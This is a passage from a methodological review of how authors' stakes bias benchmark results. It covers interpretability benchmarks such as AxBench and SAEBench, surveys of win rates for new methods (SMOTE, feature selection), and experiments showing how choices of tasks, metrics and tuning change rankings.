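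The audit therefore undermines much of the evidence from SCR and TPP, which SAEBench authors had created, but less of the evidence from RAVEL, which outsiders had designed. This is roughly what one would expect if SCR and TPP had favoured Matryoshka SAEs. However, Chanin shows only that the two metrics are unreliable, not that they favour Matryoshka SAEs.

### New designs and simple baselines

Researchers outside the SAEBench team now treat Matryoshka SAEs as the standard to improve on. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) started from a Matryoshka SAE that the SAEBench team had released. They kept the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token, froze the part of each latent that detects its concept, and retrained everything else. After seven rounds of selection and retraining, 197 latents had proved useful often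 enough to form a permanent core.

SAEs built around this core did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench metrics, particularly absorption and RAVEL, but their latents became much harder to describe in words at the lowest L0 values. In the main comparison, the core latents didn't count towards the sparsity limit, so the new SAEs could have more active latents than the other SAEs. A comparison with equal limits showed similar trends.

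*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces SAEs that beat the available baselines on SAEBench's sparse probing at both layers and both sparsity levels tested. On a larger collection of 113 data sets, the improvement was only marginal. Older designs that won on SAEBench's few probing data sets may also have been only slightly better elsewhere.

Other results cast doubt on whether even the best SAE is any good. Chanin reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, the kind of test used in RAVEL. He also cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that plain logistic regression on the model's activations beat probes built on SAEs, even with scarce data or noisy labels. Nanda co-wrote that paper despite his own stake in SAEs, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the result.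 These studies don't show which SAE design is best, but they make ranking first among SAEs less significant.

### How independent the later studies are

The table sorts the main studies by their authors' connection to the original benchmark. The last column lists the authors' own new method or procedure, if they have one.

| Benchmark | Connection | Study | Main result | New stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
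| AxBench | same authors | Wu and colleagues | RePS beats older trained steering methods but not prompting | RePS |
| AxBench | authors of a rival method | Arad and colleagues | SAEs come close to ReFT-r1 or pass it | output score |
| AxBench | authors of a rival method | Jørgensen and Hansen | SAEs come close to LoRA but not prompting | labelling procedure |
| AxBench | authors of a rival method | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | the new method comes first | new steering method |
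| SAEBench | shared author | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Matryoshka SAEs find features best and reconstruct poorly | new benchmark |
| SAEBench | shared author | Chanin | SCR and TPP are unreliable | none |
| SAEBench | authors of a rival method | Martin-Linares and Ling | a modified Matryoshka SAE does better on several metrics | modified Matryoshka SAE |

In the studies covered here, no one without a stake in the outcome reran either original ranking. Even the AxBench and Arad teams are connected, since Mueller and Belinkov, from the Arad team, worked on MIB with Atticus Geiger, an AxBench author.

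Researchers who propose a rival method are close to neutral between two older methods, such as PCA and DiffMean, but not about their own. However, they often copy the older methods' published scores instead of rerunning the methods. This is the main gap in the evidence on AxBench, because both detailed attempts to rehabilitate SAEs took the score for ReFT-r1 or LoRA from the original paper.

Of AxBench's results, prompting's first place has held up best. When Jørgensen and Hansen reran the comparison, prompting beat the SAEs they were trying to defend. The large deficit of SAEs has shrunk, and the evidence for this comes from outside the AxBench team, though from people who wanted SAEs to do well. A later method from ReFT-r1's inventors has replaced it as the best of the trained steering methods. ReFT-r1's lead over DiffMean and the simple steering vector still rests mainly on the AxBench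 team's own figures, and this result most needs an independent rerun.

Later papers found the same broad pattern as SAEBench on new data, with Matryoshka SAEs good at separating concepts and worse at reconstruction. There is less support for the count of five wins out of eight. Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs win clearly on absorption and RAVEL and narrowly on sparse probing. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Chanin, who has no Matryoshka SAE of his own to promote and has criticised SAEBench, but who also helped write it.

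## Surveys of machine-learning papers: new methods judged by their authors and by others

Eight interpretability benchmarks are too few to show how much an author's stake matters, but statisticians and machine-learning researchers have examined larger collections of papers. Most of this evidence concerns papers that introduce a method, in which its inventors choose the data sets, metrics and baselines for comparing it with older methods. Someone who builds a benchmark and enters their own method is in a similar position. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) observe that researchers who run comparison studies often hope for good results for a method they developed earlier. They suspect, but cannot show, that this hope influenced some studies intended to be neutral.

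An inventor has little to publish if the new method loses, whereas a benchmark author still has the benchmark. AxBench was publishable even though prompting steered better than both of its own methods. But most inventors use data sets that existed before their method, while benchmark authors often create the tasks and metrics themselves. Benchmark authors therefore have less need to win but more control over the result, so win rates from papers that introduce a new method don't carry over to them directly. Those rates are most relevant when one paper has to make the case for both the benchmark and the method.

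### How often new methods win in their own papers

In *The self-assessment trap* (Simply Statistics, 2011), a statistician recalls a series of talks on matching short DNA fragments to a genome. Every speaker's results table ranked the speaker's own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The statistician concluded that Bowtie was the best and that each speaker had adjusted the assessment until their own method came out ahead. Bowtie's second-place rankings were more informative than the first-place ones because the speakers had no stake in Bowtie.

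The blog post took its title from a letter published ten days earlier. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. Every method came first on at least one metric or data set. Most papers used only one or two metrics, and in those that used more, most methods did not come first on all of them. Norel and her co-authors partly blame journals and referees, who require inventors to compare their method with others and so make them "judge, jury and executioner". They also had an alternative to promote, since Stolovitzky had helped develop the DREAM challenges, in which organisers fix the assessment and developers submit methods.

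In a more systematic search, Boulesteix and colleagues screened about 5,100 articles published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012 and found 55 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones. All 43 reported the new method among the winners, but 5 of the 12 comparison papers reported no clear winner.

"Winner" is defined very loosely for the 43 papers, which fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, slightly the largest, the authors claimed that their method was better in general. In the second, they claimed similar accuracy plus another advantage, such as speed. In the third, they claimed only that it performed about as well as the others. A comparison paper counted only if it named a clear winner, so the different definitions partly explain the difference between 43 out of 43 and 7 out of 12.

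Counting only the first group leaves about 15 of the 43 papers, or 35%. The papers compared about six methods on average, so a single new method would come first by chance in 16% of them. Most of the papers tested several variants of the new method, though, and with two variants, one would come first by chance in 31%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the 35%, because general superiority is a stronger claim than a first place. Still, the survey is better evidence that authors don't publish results in which their new method loses than that they exaggerate its wins.

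A more recent count gives a more extreme result. It concerns SMOTE, a technique from 2002 for classification problems in which one class is rare, such as fraud among ordinary payments. A classifier can make few errors on such data while ignoring the rare class. SMOTE therefore adds artificial rare examples to the training data. It takes a rare example *xᵢ* and one of its nearest neighbours from the same class, *xⱼ*, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

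new example = *xᵢ* + λ(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*), with λ between 0 and 1.

If the two examples are (2, 10) and (4, 14) and λ is 0.25, the new example is (2.5, 11). Researchers have proposed many variants, which may, for instance, choose different starting examples or delete some of the new ones.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen et al., 2026) reviewed 76 prominent papers on SMOTE and related methods. Of the 69 empirical studies that proposed a method, 68 reported it as the best overall, 27 without exception and 41 with an exception that the authors stated. A typical study compared the new method with seven others. If all eight were equally likely to win, the new method would have a 12.5% chance of being best, and about nine of the 69 studies would report a win.

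These wins don't establish a ranking of the methods. Whenever a method that had led in one study appeared in a later one, it ranked below the method proposed in the later study. Steady progress would produce this pattern, but so would inventors habitually favouring their own work.

The only exception was a 2025 preprint by Yadav and Vijay. Their new method did no better than random oversampling (copying existing rare examples), class weighting (making errors on the rare class count for more) or leaving the data alone. They were also the only authors who had registered their protocol in advance. One case can't show that registration made the difference. Researchers who register a protocol may be more willing to publish a disappointing result, and Yadav and Vijay were the only ones to compare their method with class weighting.

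Intharah and colleagues chose papers that were highly cited for their age or had appeared in leading venues. Papers with impressive results probably meet these criteria more easily, which would raise the win rate. AI agents extracted and coded the data following the researchers' written rules. The researchers checked samples of this work and had other AI sessions repeat part of it without seeing the first answers.

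*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) covers 28 prominent papers from 1994 to 2025 on filter methods for feature selection. These methods pick the most useful columns of a data table before a model trains on it, without using the model. The researchers calculated a win rate for 25 of the papers, defined as the share of data sets on which a paper's new method beat every baseline. The win rates ranged from 33.3% to 100% and averaged 78.0%. Ten papers had a win rate of 100%.

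When a paper reported several configurations, Ebiele and her co-authors used the one with the highest win rate, which inflates the average. They also looked mainly for methods that researchers regularly use as baselines, or for extensions of those methods. Methods usually become baselines because they work well, so some of the wins, particularly the early ones, probably reflect real improvements.

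The average win rate of new methods fell from 100% in the five papers before 2010 to 75.7% in the 2010s and 68.5% in the 2020s, but papers also began to include more baselines. The early papers compared an average of 2.0 new methods with 2.6 baselines, so one of the new methods would win by chance about 43% of the time. In the 2020s, the averages were 1.4 and 7.7, which lowers that figure to about 15%. New methods therefore went from winning a little over twice as often as chance would predict to winning more than four times as often.

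The table compares the counts.

| Survey | Papers | What counts as a win | Win rate | Chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulesteix and colleagues | 43 | authors claim general superiority | about 35% | 16–31% |
| Intharah and colleagues | 69 | authors call their method best overall | 99% | about 12.5% |
| Ebiele and colleagues | 25 | new method beats all baselines on a data set | 78% | about 26% |

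Interpretability benchmark authors seem to report wins for their own methods less often than this, even though chance alone would often have given them a larger share of wins. The sample of benchmarks is small, but the difference is what we would expect if losing usually matters less to benchmark authors than to inventors.

### What the winning papers measured and left out

A method that its authors call the best overall can still lose some of the individual tests. In 29 of the SMOTE papers, Intharah and colleagues could compare the scores of the new method and plain SMOTE for each data set. The new method won 1,102 times, lost 293 times and tied 100 times, so it won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties (uncertainty range 73.3% to 84.5%). SMOTE won at least once in 24 of the 29 papers, but this evidence against the new method didn't change the authors' conclusion.

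The new methods won 75–83% of the comparisons on four of the most common metrics. On precision, the share of the classifier's flags that are correct, they won only 62 comparisons and lost 47. On specificity, the share of ordinary cases that the classifier does not flag, SMOTE won six of seven comparisons.

This pattern arises because adding rare examples to the training data makes a classifier predict the rare class more often, so it finds more rare cases but also raises more false alarms. G-mean, the most popular metric in these papers, rewards this tradeoff. It is the square root of the product of the share of rare cases found and the share of ordinary cases not flagged.

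Suppose there are 10 rare and 1,000 ordinary cases. A classifier finds 4 of the rare ones and raises 10 false alarms. Its G-mean is √(0.4 × 0.99) = 0.63, and 29% of its alarms are correct. After resampling, it finds 8 rare cases and raises 100 false alarms. Its G-mean rises to √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85, but only 7% of its alarms are correct. Lowering the classifier's alarm threshold could have the same effect without artificial data.

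G-mean appeared in 41 of the 71 empirical studies, and its share rose in every period. The authors mostly justified it by its popularity. Once a few papers show clear gains on a metric, later authors need it to compare their results with those papers' results. The metric then continues to favour methods of this type, even if no one chose it for that reason.

The 71 studies often left out simple competitors. Only three included a method that just moves the threshold, and only Yadav and Vijay included ordinary class weighting. The share that tested a classifier without any resampling fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. Feature-selection papers have the same problem. Only six of the 28 that Ebiele and colleagues examined reported the obvious baseline of keeping all the columns. In those six, the new methods beat the other baselines on an average of 85% of data sets, but beat this one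 on only 74%.

Intharah and colleagues found that the authors' weakest practice was how they chose settings. In 35 of the 71 studies, the authors chose their method's configuration, or the amount of resampling, after seeing results on the data they used for the final comparison. This favors whichever method has more configurations to choose from. The inventors of one variant, G-SMOTE, chose from 294 configurations of their own method and two of SMOTE. The practice rose from 36% of studies before 2010 to 54% since 2021.

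Many authors modify data sets before using them, for example by removing rare examples to make the problem harder, and some generate their own. If they did this to help their new methods, those methods should win more often on such data. New methods won 75.3% of the comparisons on modified or generated data and 80.1% on the rest. The difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that authors tailored the data to their methods.

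New methods also won more often on data sets in which many of the rare examples lay close to the other class or far from the rest of their own class. Several variants are designed for these cases, so some of their success may be real. Intharah and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they ran it only on the data sets they could identify and measure, most of which were small.

### Following the same two methods into later papers

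In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) tried to separate real progress from favourable treatment by tracking the same pair of methods across papers.

They studied a chip that measures methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at about 450,000 places in the human genome. The raw measurements need cleaning before anyone can analyse them, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this. The design works as follows:

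1. Method A already exists. The inventors of method B publish it and compare it with A. They have an interest in B winning.
2. Other researchers later compare A and B again. They may be writing a neutral comparison study or introducing a method C of their own, which still leaves them fairly neutral between A and B.
3. For each pair, Buchka and colleagues recorded how often the newer method beat the older one in the introducing paper and in the later, neutral comparisons.

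Each B is compared with the same A both times, so the general tendency of newer methods to be better can't explain a difference between the two rates.

Buchka and his co-authors found 27 relevant papers and analysed them in two ways. First they counted each paper's overall result for a pair, which gave 19 pairs. Then they counted each separate test within a paper, which gave 28. A tie counted as half a win.

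| Unit | Introducing papers | Neutral comparisons | Drop | Neutral rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) | 30.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Separate test | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) | 22.0 points | 11.2 points |

The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons in the introducing papers. At the neutral rate, it would have won about 12. If the two methods in each pair were equally good, the newer one would win half the time. In the introducing papers, it won 44.7 percentage points more often than that, and about two thirds of this advantage disappeared in neutral comparisons. Counting separate tests gives almost the same proportion, with 22.0 of 33.2 points lost.

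Newer methods beat older ones more often than not even when the researchers comparing them had no stake in either, which suggests progress. The true rate may be lower than these figures suggest, because later researchers choose which methods to include and are more likely to pick those with a good reputation. New methods that everyone ignored are therefore missing from neutral comparisons.

The 30-point drop is consistent with inventors favouring their own work, but luck in the first comparison may also explain some of it. In a dissertation on benchmark studies, Sauer considers researchers' expertise and mismatches between the original and later studies' settings as possible explanations, alongside optimistic bias. The drop is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of favouritism in these papers than as a measurement of it.

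The study has several other limits. It covers one narrow field, and its authors didn't search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced a method and expected those papers to report optimistic results, which could have influenced how he read unclear graphs. The count ignores the size of each win. Because many comparisons involve the same methods or come from the same paper, Buchka and colleagues couldn't calculate confidence intervals. Anne-Laure Boulesteix, a member of the team, had been calling for neutral comparison studies since 2013, so the result supported a position she already held. The team did publish its data and code, so others can check the readings for bias.

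Comparing authors' results with other researchers' results for the same methods is still the most useful idea in this literature for judging interpretability benchmarks. For example, researchers with no stake in ReFT-r1 or DiffMean could rerun both and compare their results with the original ones.

### Independent tests of SMOTE and its variants

Such reruns exist for SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kovács (2019), who programmed 85 resampling methods and tested them on 104 data sets with four types of classifier. He ranked them by an average over several metrics, including AUROC. The ten best methods had almost the same average AUROC, between 0.901 and 0.904.

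Plain SMOTE wasn't among the leaders, but for each type of classifier, the best of the 85 methods beat its average AUC by only 0.003 to 0.009. Picking the best of so many methods after seeing the scores also tends to exaggerate the gain. If each new variant had clearly improved on its predecessors, as the sequence of winning papers suggests, the total gain should have been much larger. The inventors' claims to have beaten SMOTE may often have been true, but the improvements were small.

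A paper that introduces a method can be right that the method wins and still leave a wrong impression of how much the win matters. A variant that scores 0.002 higher than SMOTE on four out of five data sets has a win rate of 80%, about the rate Intharah and colleagues found, but the difference would be negligible to someone choosing a method.

Kovács also found that resampling was better than doing nothing. With support vector machines, a common classifier, the average AUC rose from 0.857 without resampling to 0.900 with SMOTE. But he didn't test class weighting, adjusted thresholds, or strong classifiers that combine many decision trees. When later researchers tested these, most of the benefit disappeared. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) concluded that balancing the classes helps weak classifiers but doesn't improve the predictions of strong ones. Sakho and colleagues (2026) compared ten strategies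 on 13 data sets and found that leaving the data alone was competitive on most of the data sets.

Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark and got similar results. Across 106 data sets and six classifiers, SMOTE gave a higher G-mean than not resampling in 83.5% of cases, but a higher AUC in only 49.7%. With two strong classifiers, a random forest and gradient boosting, none of ten other oversampling methods had a higher AUC than SMOTE. Adjusting the threshold without adding data gave a better G-mean than SMOTE.

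Studies from medicine point to a problem that the papers introducing these methods missed. The rare class is more common in artificially balanced data than in reality, so a classifier trained on such data overestimates each patient's risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) showed this for a standard statistical model, and several teams have since confirmed it on clinical data. None of the 71 studies in the SMOTE review measured whether the predicted probabilities were accurate.

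The inventors of SMOTE variants mainly compared their methods with each other's, on metrics that suited all of them, and rarely asked whether anyone needed these methods at all. This is a different failure from favouring one variant over another, and a neutral comparison of the variants with the same metrics and classifiers would not have corrected it. SAEBench, which mainly ranks SAEs against one another, has a similar limitation.

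Intharah and colleagues, who gathered the independent evidence, aren't entirely disinterested either. They found the outside studies through web searches rather than a systematic procedure, and they use them to argue that a new SMOTE variant should no longer count as a contribution in itself. But they have no competing method to promote, and they report Kovács's more favourable results too.

### Deep learning on tables and a benchmark with its own method

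Deep learning has had a similar history on tabular data (rows and columns, such as patient records). Ebiele and colleagues recount how researchers introduced a series of neural networks for such data and reported that their networks performed very well. In 2022, two teams compared neural networks with older models based on decision trees. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that the tree-based models did better on typical tables. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon found that tree-based models also did better on data sets from the papers that had introduced the neural networks.

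The second result is harder for the inventors to dismiss, because the later team tested the networks on data the inventors had chosen. Ebiele and colleagues point to uneven tuning as one likely cause. In the deep-learning papers, researchers had often tried few settings for the tree-based models, even though these train much faster and are therefore easier to tune.

The finding applied to the networks of that time. In 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that their neural network, trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed all earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Intharah and colleagues, who had no part in developing the network, later tested a newer version of it on 38 mostly small data sets. It had a higher AUC than both a random forest and gradient boosting, by a median of 0.014 to 0.028. They ran each model in only one configuration, so the tree-based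 models might have come closer with better tuning. Even so, the inventors' claim held up much better than the earlier ones.

A 2024 benchmark from the same field resembles AxBench more closely than any of the surveys. Cherepanova and colleagues compared ways of selecting features for neural networks on tabular data and introduced their own method, Deep Lasso, in the same paper. They reported that Deep Lasso outperformed selection by a random forest and by XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting.

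Ebiele and colleagues use the paper as an example of poor evaluation. They object that Cherepanova and colleagues searched a smaller range of settings for the tree-based models than Grinsztajn and colleagues had, used 12 data sets instead of 45, and left out several of the strongest tree-based models. They also object that the benchmark used the trees only to select features for neural networks, not to make predictions.

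The last complaint is weak, because the benchmark was about selecting features for neural networks. For the same reason, Deep Lasso's win doesn't contradict the finding that trees predict better than neural networks on tabular data. The objection about tuning is more serious, since a random forest with poor settings may also be worse at selecting features. But Ebiele and colleagues didn't rerun the comparison with a wider range of settings, so they show only that the benchmark could have favoured Deep Lasso.

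## Experiments on how design choices decide the winner

The surveys compared finished papers, so they could show that new methods win suspiciously often, but not which of the inventors' decisions produced the wins. Experiments can identify those decisions by repeating a comparison with some of the choices changed. The results suggest that inventors can get these wins without being dishonest, because researchers usually have several reasonable options, and different options favour different methods.

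### One study and 288 rankings

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. Herrmann and Boulesteix had both worked on the original study, so neither had an obvious reason to make it look unreliable. The team kept the methods the same and varied four other choices:

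- **Data sets.** They used all 18 data sets or one of eight smaller groups, such as those with the most patients or those with the fewest.
- **Metric.** The integrated Brier score measures whether a method predicts accurate probabilities and ranks patients correctly by risk. The C-index measures only the ranking.
- **Failed runs.** Methods sometimes fail to produce a result, and the team tried four ways of filling in the missing scores.
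- **Aggregation.** They combined the results by mean score, median score, mean rank or number of first places.

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, and most of the options are easy to defend. For example, failed runs can be scored in several ways. On the Brier score, lower is better and random prediction gets 0.25. If a method fails in 30% of its runs and averages 0.15 on the rest, a researcher could fill the gaps with that average, or with 0.25 because a method that fails has predicted nothing. A compromise that accounts for the failure rate gives 0.25 − 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.18.

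Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others reached second place. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, came third at least once, even though it uses no information about the individual patient. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once. The rankings weren't arbitrary, though, since Clinical Only, a simple reference method, came first or second in about half of the combinations.

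Because an honest researcher wouldn't try all 288 combinations and publish the best one, Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who favours one method. This researcher starts from the original study's choices and reconsiders them one at a time, always keeping the option that suits the favourite. Eight of the 13 methods reached the best rank they had achieved in any combination, and three others finished one place below their best. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes. The simulation doesn't measure how often researchers make such changes.

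The choice of metric and data sets affected the rankings most. With both fixed, how the team handled failed runs and aggregated results usually made much less difference. Rankings were more stable with the C-index than with the Brier score, and they varied more when the team used fewer data sets. The sensitivity to the number of data sets is a concern for interpretability benchmarks, because many cover only a few tasks and models.

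The original study was easy to overturn because many of the differences between methods were small and the scores varied widely across data sets. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. If one method had been far better than the rest, the same choices would have changed its rank much less.

### Exchanging designs between rival inventors

The 288 combinations came from one team's ideas about what other researchers might do, whereas *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* uses designs that the inventors of methods actually chose. Nießl and three co-authors took two methods for the same problem and reproduced the results from the paper that introduced each one. They then tested each method with the other paper's data, competing methods and metrics. They did this for two pairs.

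PINSPlus and NEMO sort cancer patients into groups that may have different forms of the disease. Nobody knows the true groups, so the methods' inventors checked, for example, whether survival times differed between groups. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes whose activity differs between two conditions, and their inventors tested them mainly on simulated data, for which the right answers are known.

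| Method | With its inventors' design | With the rival's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | clearly the best of four methods | among the worst three of eight at finding groups with different survival |
| NEMO | first or tied for first on two of four measures | the best of four methods |
| SFMEB | first in 13 of 15 settings | last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | strong in many settings, with some complete failures | last in 10 of 15 settings |

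Three of the four methods did worse when tested outside the experimental design of the paper that proposed them. When the researchers varied each part of the design separately, the data had the largest effect in both pairs of methods. For SFMEB and MBCdeg, changing the competing methods made almost no difference.

The result for PINSPlus is surprising because both papers took the same types of data from the same public source. The NEMO paper used ten cancers, all among the 34 in the PINSPlus paper, where PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival for nine of those ten. The two teams prepared the data differently, for instance in how they handled missing values and which measurements they kept, and this seems to explain most of the change in PINSPlus's results. Readers of either paper would probably have considered these steps routine.

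Of the four, NEMO is the closest to a method proposed by a benchmark's own authors. Its inventors had published a benchmark a year earlier and added NEMO's results to it. Because the benchmark came first, they could hardly have fitted it to NEMO's results. They could have fitted NEMO to the benchmark, but then it should have done worse with the other team's design, and NEMO was the only method that held up there. Even so, PINSPlus did better on its own inventors' 34 data sets, finding significant survival differences in 25 of them, while NEMO found them in only 16.

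The researchers discuss four explanations for such drops in performance. Inventors may choose a design that suits their method, or tune the method to the design. Later users may know less about how to run the method. The new design may also require something the method wasn't built to do, or fail to test its strengths. For example, SFMEB avoids a correction step that can go wrong on difficult data, but MBCdeg's simulations didn't include the kind of data where avoiding that step helps most.

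The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied the designs, not the inventors' motives or the users' skill. The researchers were new to the methods and mostly kept the inventors' settings on unfamiliar data, which may have lowered the scores. They don't assume that any of the four teams chose a design to favor its own method.

### Choosing the tasks

A stake in one method can affect a benchmark's result in at least five ways: through the choice of tasks, the choice of metrics, the effort spent on tuning, the search for bugs, and the number of variants tried. The evidence is strongest for the choice of tasks.

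In an early demonstration, Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the rankings of several established benchmarks using different sets of tasks. SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Six different models came first across these selections, and nearly 60 of the selections produced different top threes. Most of the about 55 models compared never came first, but the choice of tasks decided which of the six did.

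Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, was even more sensitive to the choice of tasks. Leaving out one task changed the winner, and leaving out a different one made a third model win. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any individual task.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the same problem in time-series forecasting, which predicts quantities such as electricity use. A journal published their study in 2026 as *There are no Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They trained more than 3,500 networks to compare five leading models on 14 data sets. iTransformer had the lowest average error, 0.570, compared with 0.712 for the runner-up, TimeXer. Almost all of this lead came from a single data set of brain recordings. Without it, the averages are 0.483 and 0.486. Any of three models could also win, depending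 on which forecast length the researchers left out.

A bad method can look good if the data sets are chosen to suit it. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. The method beat the baseline on all 20 hand-picked data sets but did not improve on it across the whole archive. An outsider who saw only the 20 results could not have told whether the data sets were chosen before or after the results were known.

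### Choosing the metrics

The 288 rankings are direct evidence for this route, since switching from the Brier score to the C-index changed most of them considerably. Dehghani and colleagues mention a similar case from recommender systems, where the same methods ranked in a different order when researchers used a different metric.

An invented example shows how little it can take. Suppose four interpretability methods have these scores out of 100 on five metrics:

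| Method | Detection | Separation | Reconstruction | Description | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 65 | 65.0 |
| B | 60 | 76 | 65 | 71 | 49 | 64.2 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 50 | 60 | 78 | 64.6 |
| D | 55 | 70 | 81 | 65 | 51 | 64.4 |

Method A has the best average over all five metrics. But any of the other three can win if the author drops a single metric:

- Without detection, D wins with 66.8. The author could argue that counting words works nearly as well as looking inside the model.
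- Without reconstruction, C wins with 68.3. The author could argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't make a method's concepts understandable.
- Without steering, B wins with 68.0, narrowly ahead of D. The author could argue that a language model's judgement of the output is too unreliable.

A researcher could reasonably and sincerely believe any of the three arguments. There are 16 ways to keep at least three of the five metrics. Method A wins under five of these selections, B under two, C under four and D under five. B would therefore win 12.5% of the time if the author chose a selection at random, but could win every time if B's inventor chose after seeing the scores.

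The winner also depends on how results are counted. B has the lowest average but ranks first on two of the five metrics, more than any other method, so its inventor could keep all five and still claim the most first places. Similarly, iTransformer's inventors reported that it had the lowest squared error in 33% of individual tests, but the figure rose to 71% when they averaged over forecast lengths and combined four similar data sets into one.

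The choice of metrics can change the winner in this example because the four averages are close. If A scored 15 points higher on every metric, it would win with all 16 selections. The choice is therefore most likely to decide the winner when the methods have different strengths but similar overall quality.

### Tuning, bugs and extra variants

To remove the inventors' usual advantage in tuning, Brigato and colleagues tuned five models about equally, allowing 40 trials for each search over settings such as model size and learning rate. The papers introducing PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer had reported that their own models had the lowest squared error in 81% to 94% of the tests. After equal tuning, the five models' average ranks lay between 2.9 and 3.2, close to the 3 that each would average if all were equally good.

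Brigato and colleagues also checked that their tuned models roughly matched or beat the results reported in the original papers on three common groups of data sets. This makes it unlikely that they simply ran all the models badly. But they changed the data sets as well as the tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the inventors' advantage came from tuning alone. A cleaner test would use one benchmark and vary only the number of tuning trials each method gets.

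Both cancer papers used the same older method, SNF, as a rival, but one allowed it at most five patient groups and the other allowed 15. In the cross-design experiment, the two versions often gave quite different results, though neither was consistently better. This is a small piece of evidence that a rival's score can depend on choices its inventors never made, even when nobody is trying to weaken the method.

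There is much less evidence on whether researchers look harder for bugs when their own method does badly. The one relevant case comes from the paper that introduced SFMEB. A default option in the software changed some AUC values to one minus the correct value, so a rival method with a true score of 0.3 would appear to have 0.7. SFMEB's inventors missed the error even though it affected only the rivals and made them look better than they were.

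This fits the idea of selective bug-hunting, since SFMEB won anyway and its inventors had little reason to be suspicious. But they may just as well have overlooked the error for ordinary reasons. A proper test would involve planting errors in researchers' code, some that help their own method and some that hurt it, and recording which ones they find.

Trying many variants can produce a winner by luck alone. Suppose ten variants of a method are equally good, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring variant will on average score about 3 points too high. If the inventors report only that variant, a fair comparison would give each rival method the same number of attempts.

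*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) provides direct evidence that selective reporting can raise scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by which answers people prefer. The site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers then submitted several variants to the real site and found that this could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so. The size of the effect won't carry over to interpretability benchmarks, which measure different things with different amounts of noise, but picking the best of several results raises the reported score in the same way.

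### What benchmark authors control and what later entrants inherit

Authors who only propose a method can use all five routes to some extent, but benchmark authors have more freedom on each one until they publish. Anyone who enters a method after publication has lost some of this freedom.

| Route | What benchmark authors can do in addition | Does a fixed public benchmark close it for later entrants? |
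|---|---|---|
| Tasks | create tasks and change them after seeing scores | yes, if entrants report every task |
| Metrics | define what counts as a right answer and how to combine scores | yes, if entrants report every metric |
| Tuning | set the rivals' published scores, which others may copy | no, unless the rules limit tuning for every method |
| Bugs | decide how carefully to check the shared code | partly, if the code is public |
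| Variants | try versions of the benchmark as well as the method | no |

In the last row, benchmark authors have extra chances of a lucky win because they can vary the benchmark as well as the method. An inventor who tries ten variants of a method on a fixed benchmark has ten chances, while an author who also considers five versions of the benchmark has 50. The 50 results are related, so they aren't equivalent to 50 independent attempts, but the author still has more results to choose from.

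A fixed benchmark can close the first two routes only if later researchers use all of it. The UCR archive paper quotes researchers who tested their method on 48 of the archive's 85 data sets, chosen because they were small. The reason may have been practical, but it meant the researchers were again choosing their own tasks. One of the later steering papers likewise reported scores for only two of AxBench's four sites.

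Keeping the benchmark fixed also preserves any advantage that its authors built into it. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) points out that curated collections usually don't adapt when the available data sets or the aims of the evaluation change. A later author can add new tasks, but someone is then free again to choose which ones.

Tuning and trying variants may become more of a problem as a benchmark gets older. Dehghani and colleagues describe how researchers build up tricks for a particular benchmark, so a new type of method has to compete with methods that have been adjusted for years. When the test data are public, researchers can also learn from each published score what works on them. In theory, enough of this feedback can make the scores meaningless, but the effect may be smaller in practice. A study of machine-learning competitions that Dehghani and colleagues cite found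 no significant overfitting from repeated use of the test data in classification contests.

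## Safeguards within the paper: disclosure, equal tuning and registration in advance

Benchmark authors may bias a comparison without noticing. Most safeguards still let them enter their own methods, but either limit their influence on the result or make that influence easier to see. Excluding those methods would be the simplest remedy, but it would make some benchmarks worse.

### The case for letting authors compete

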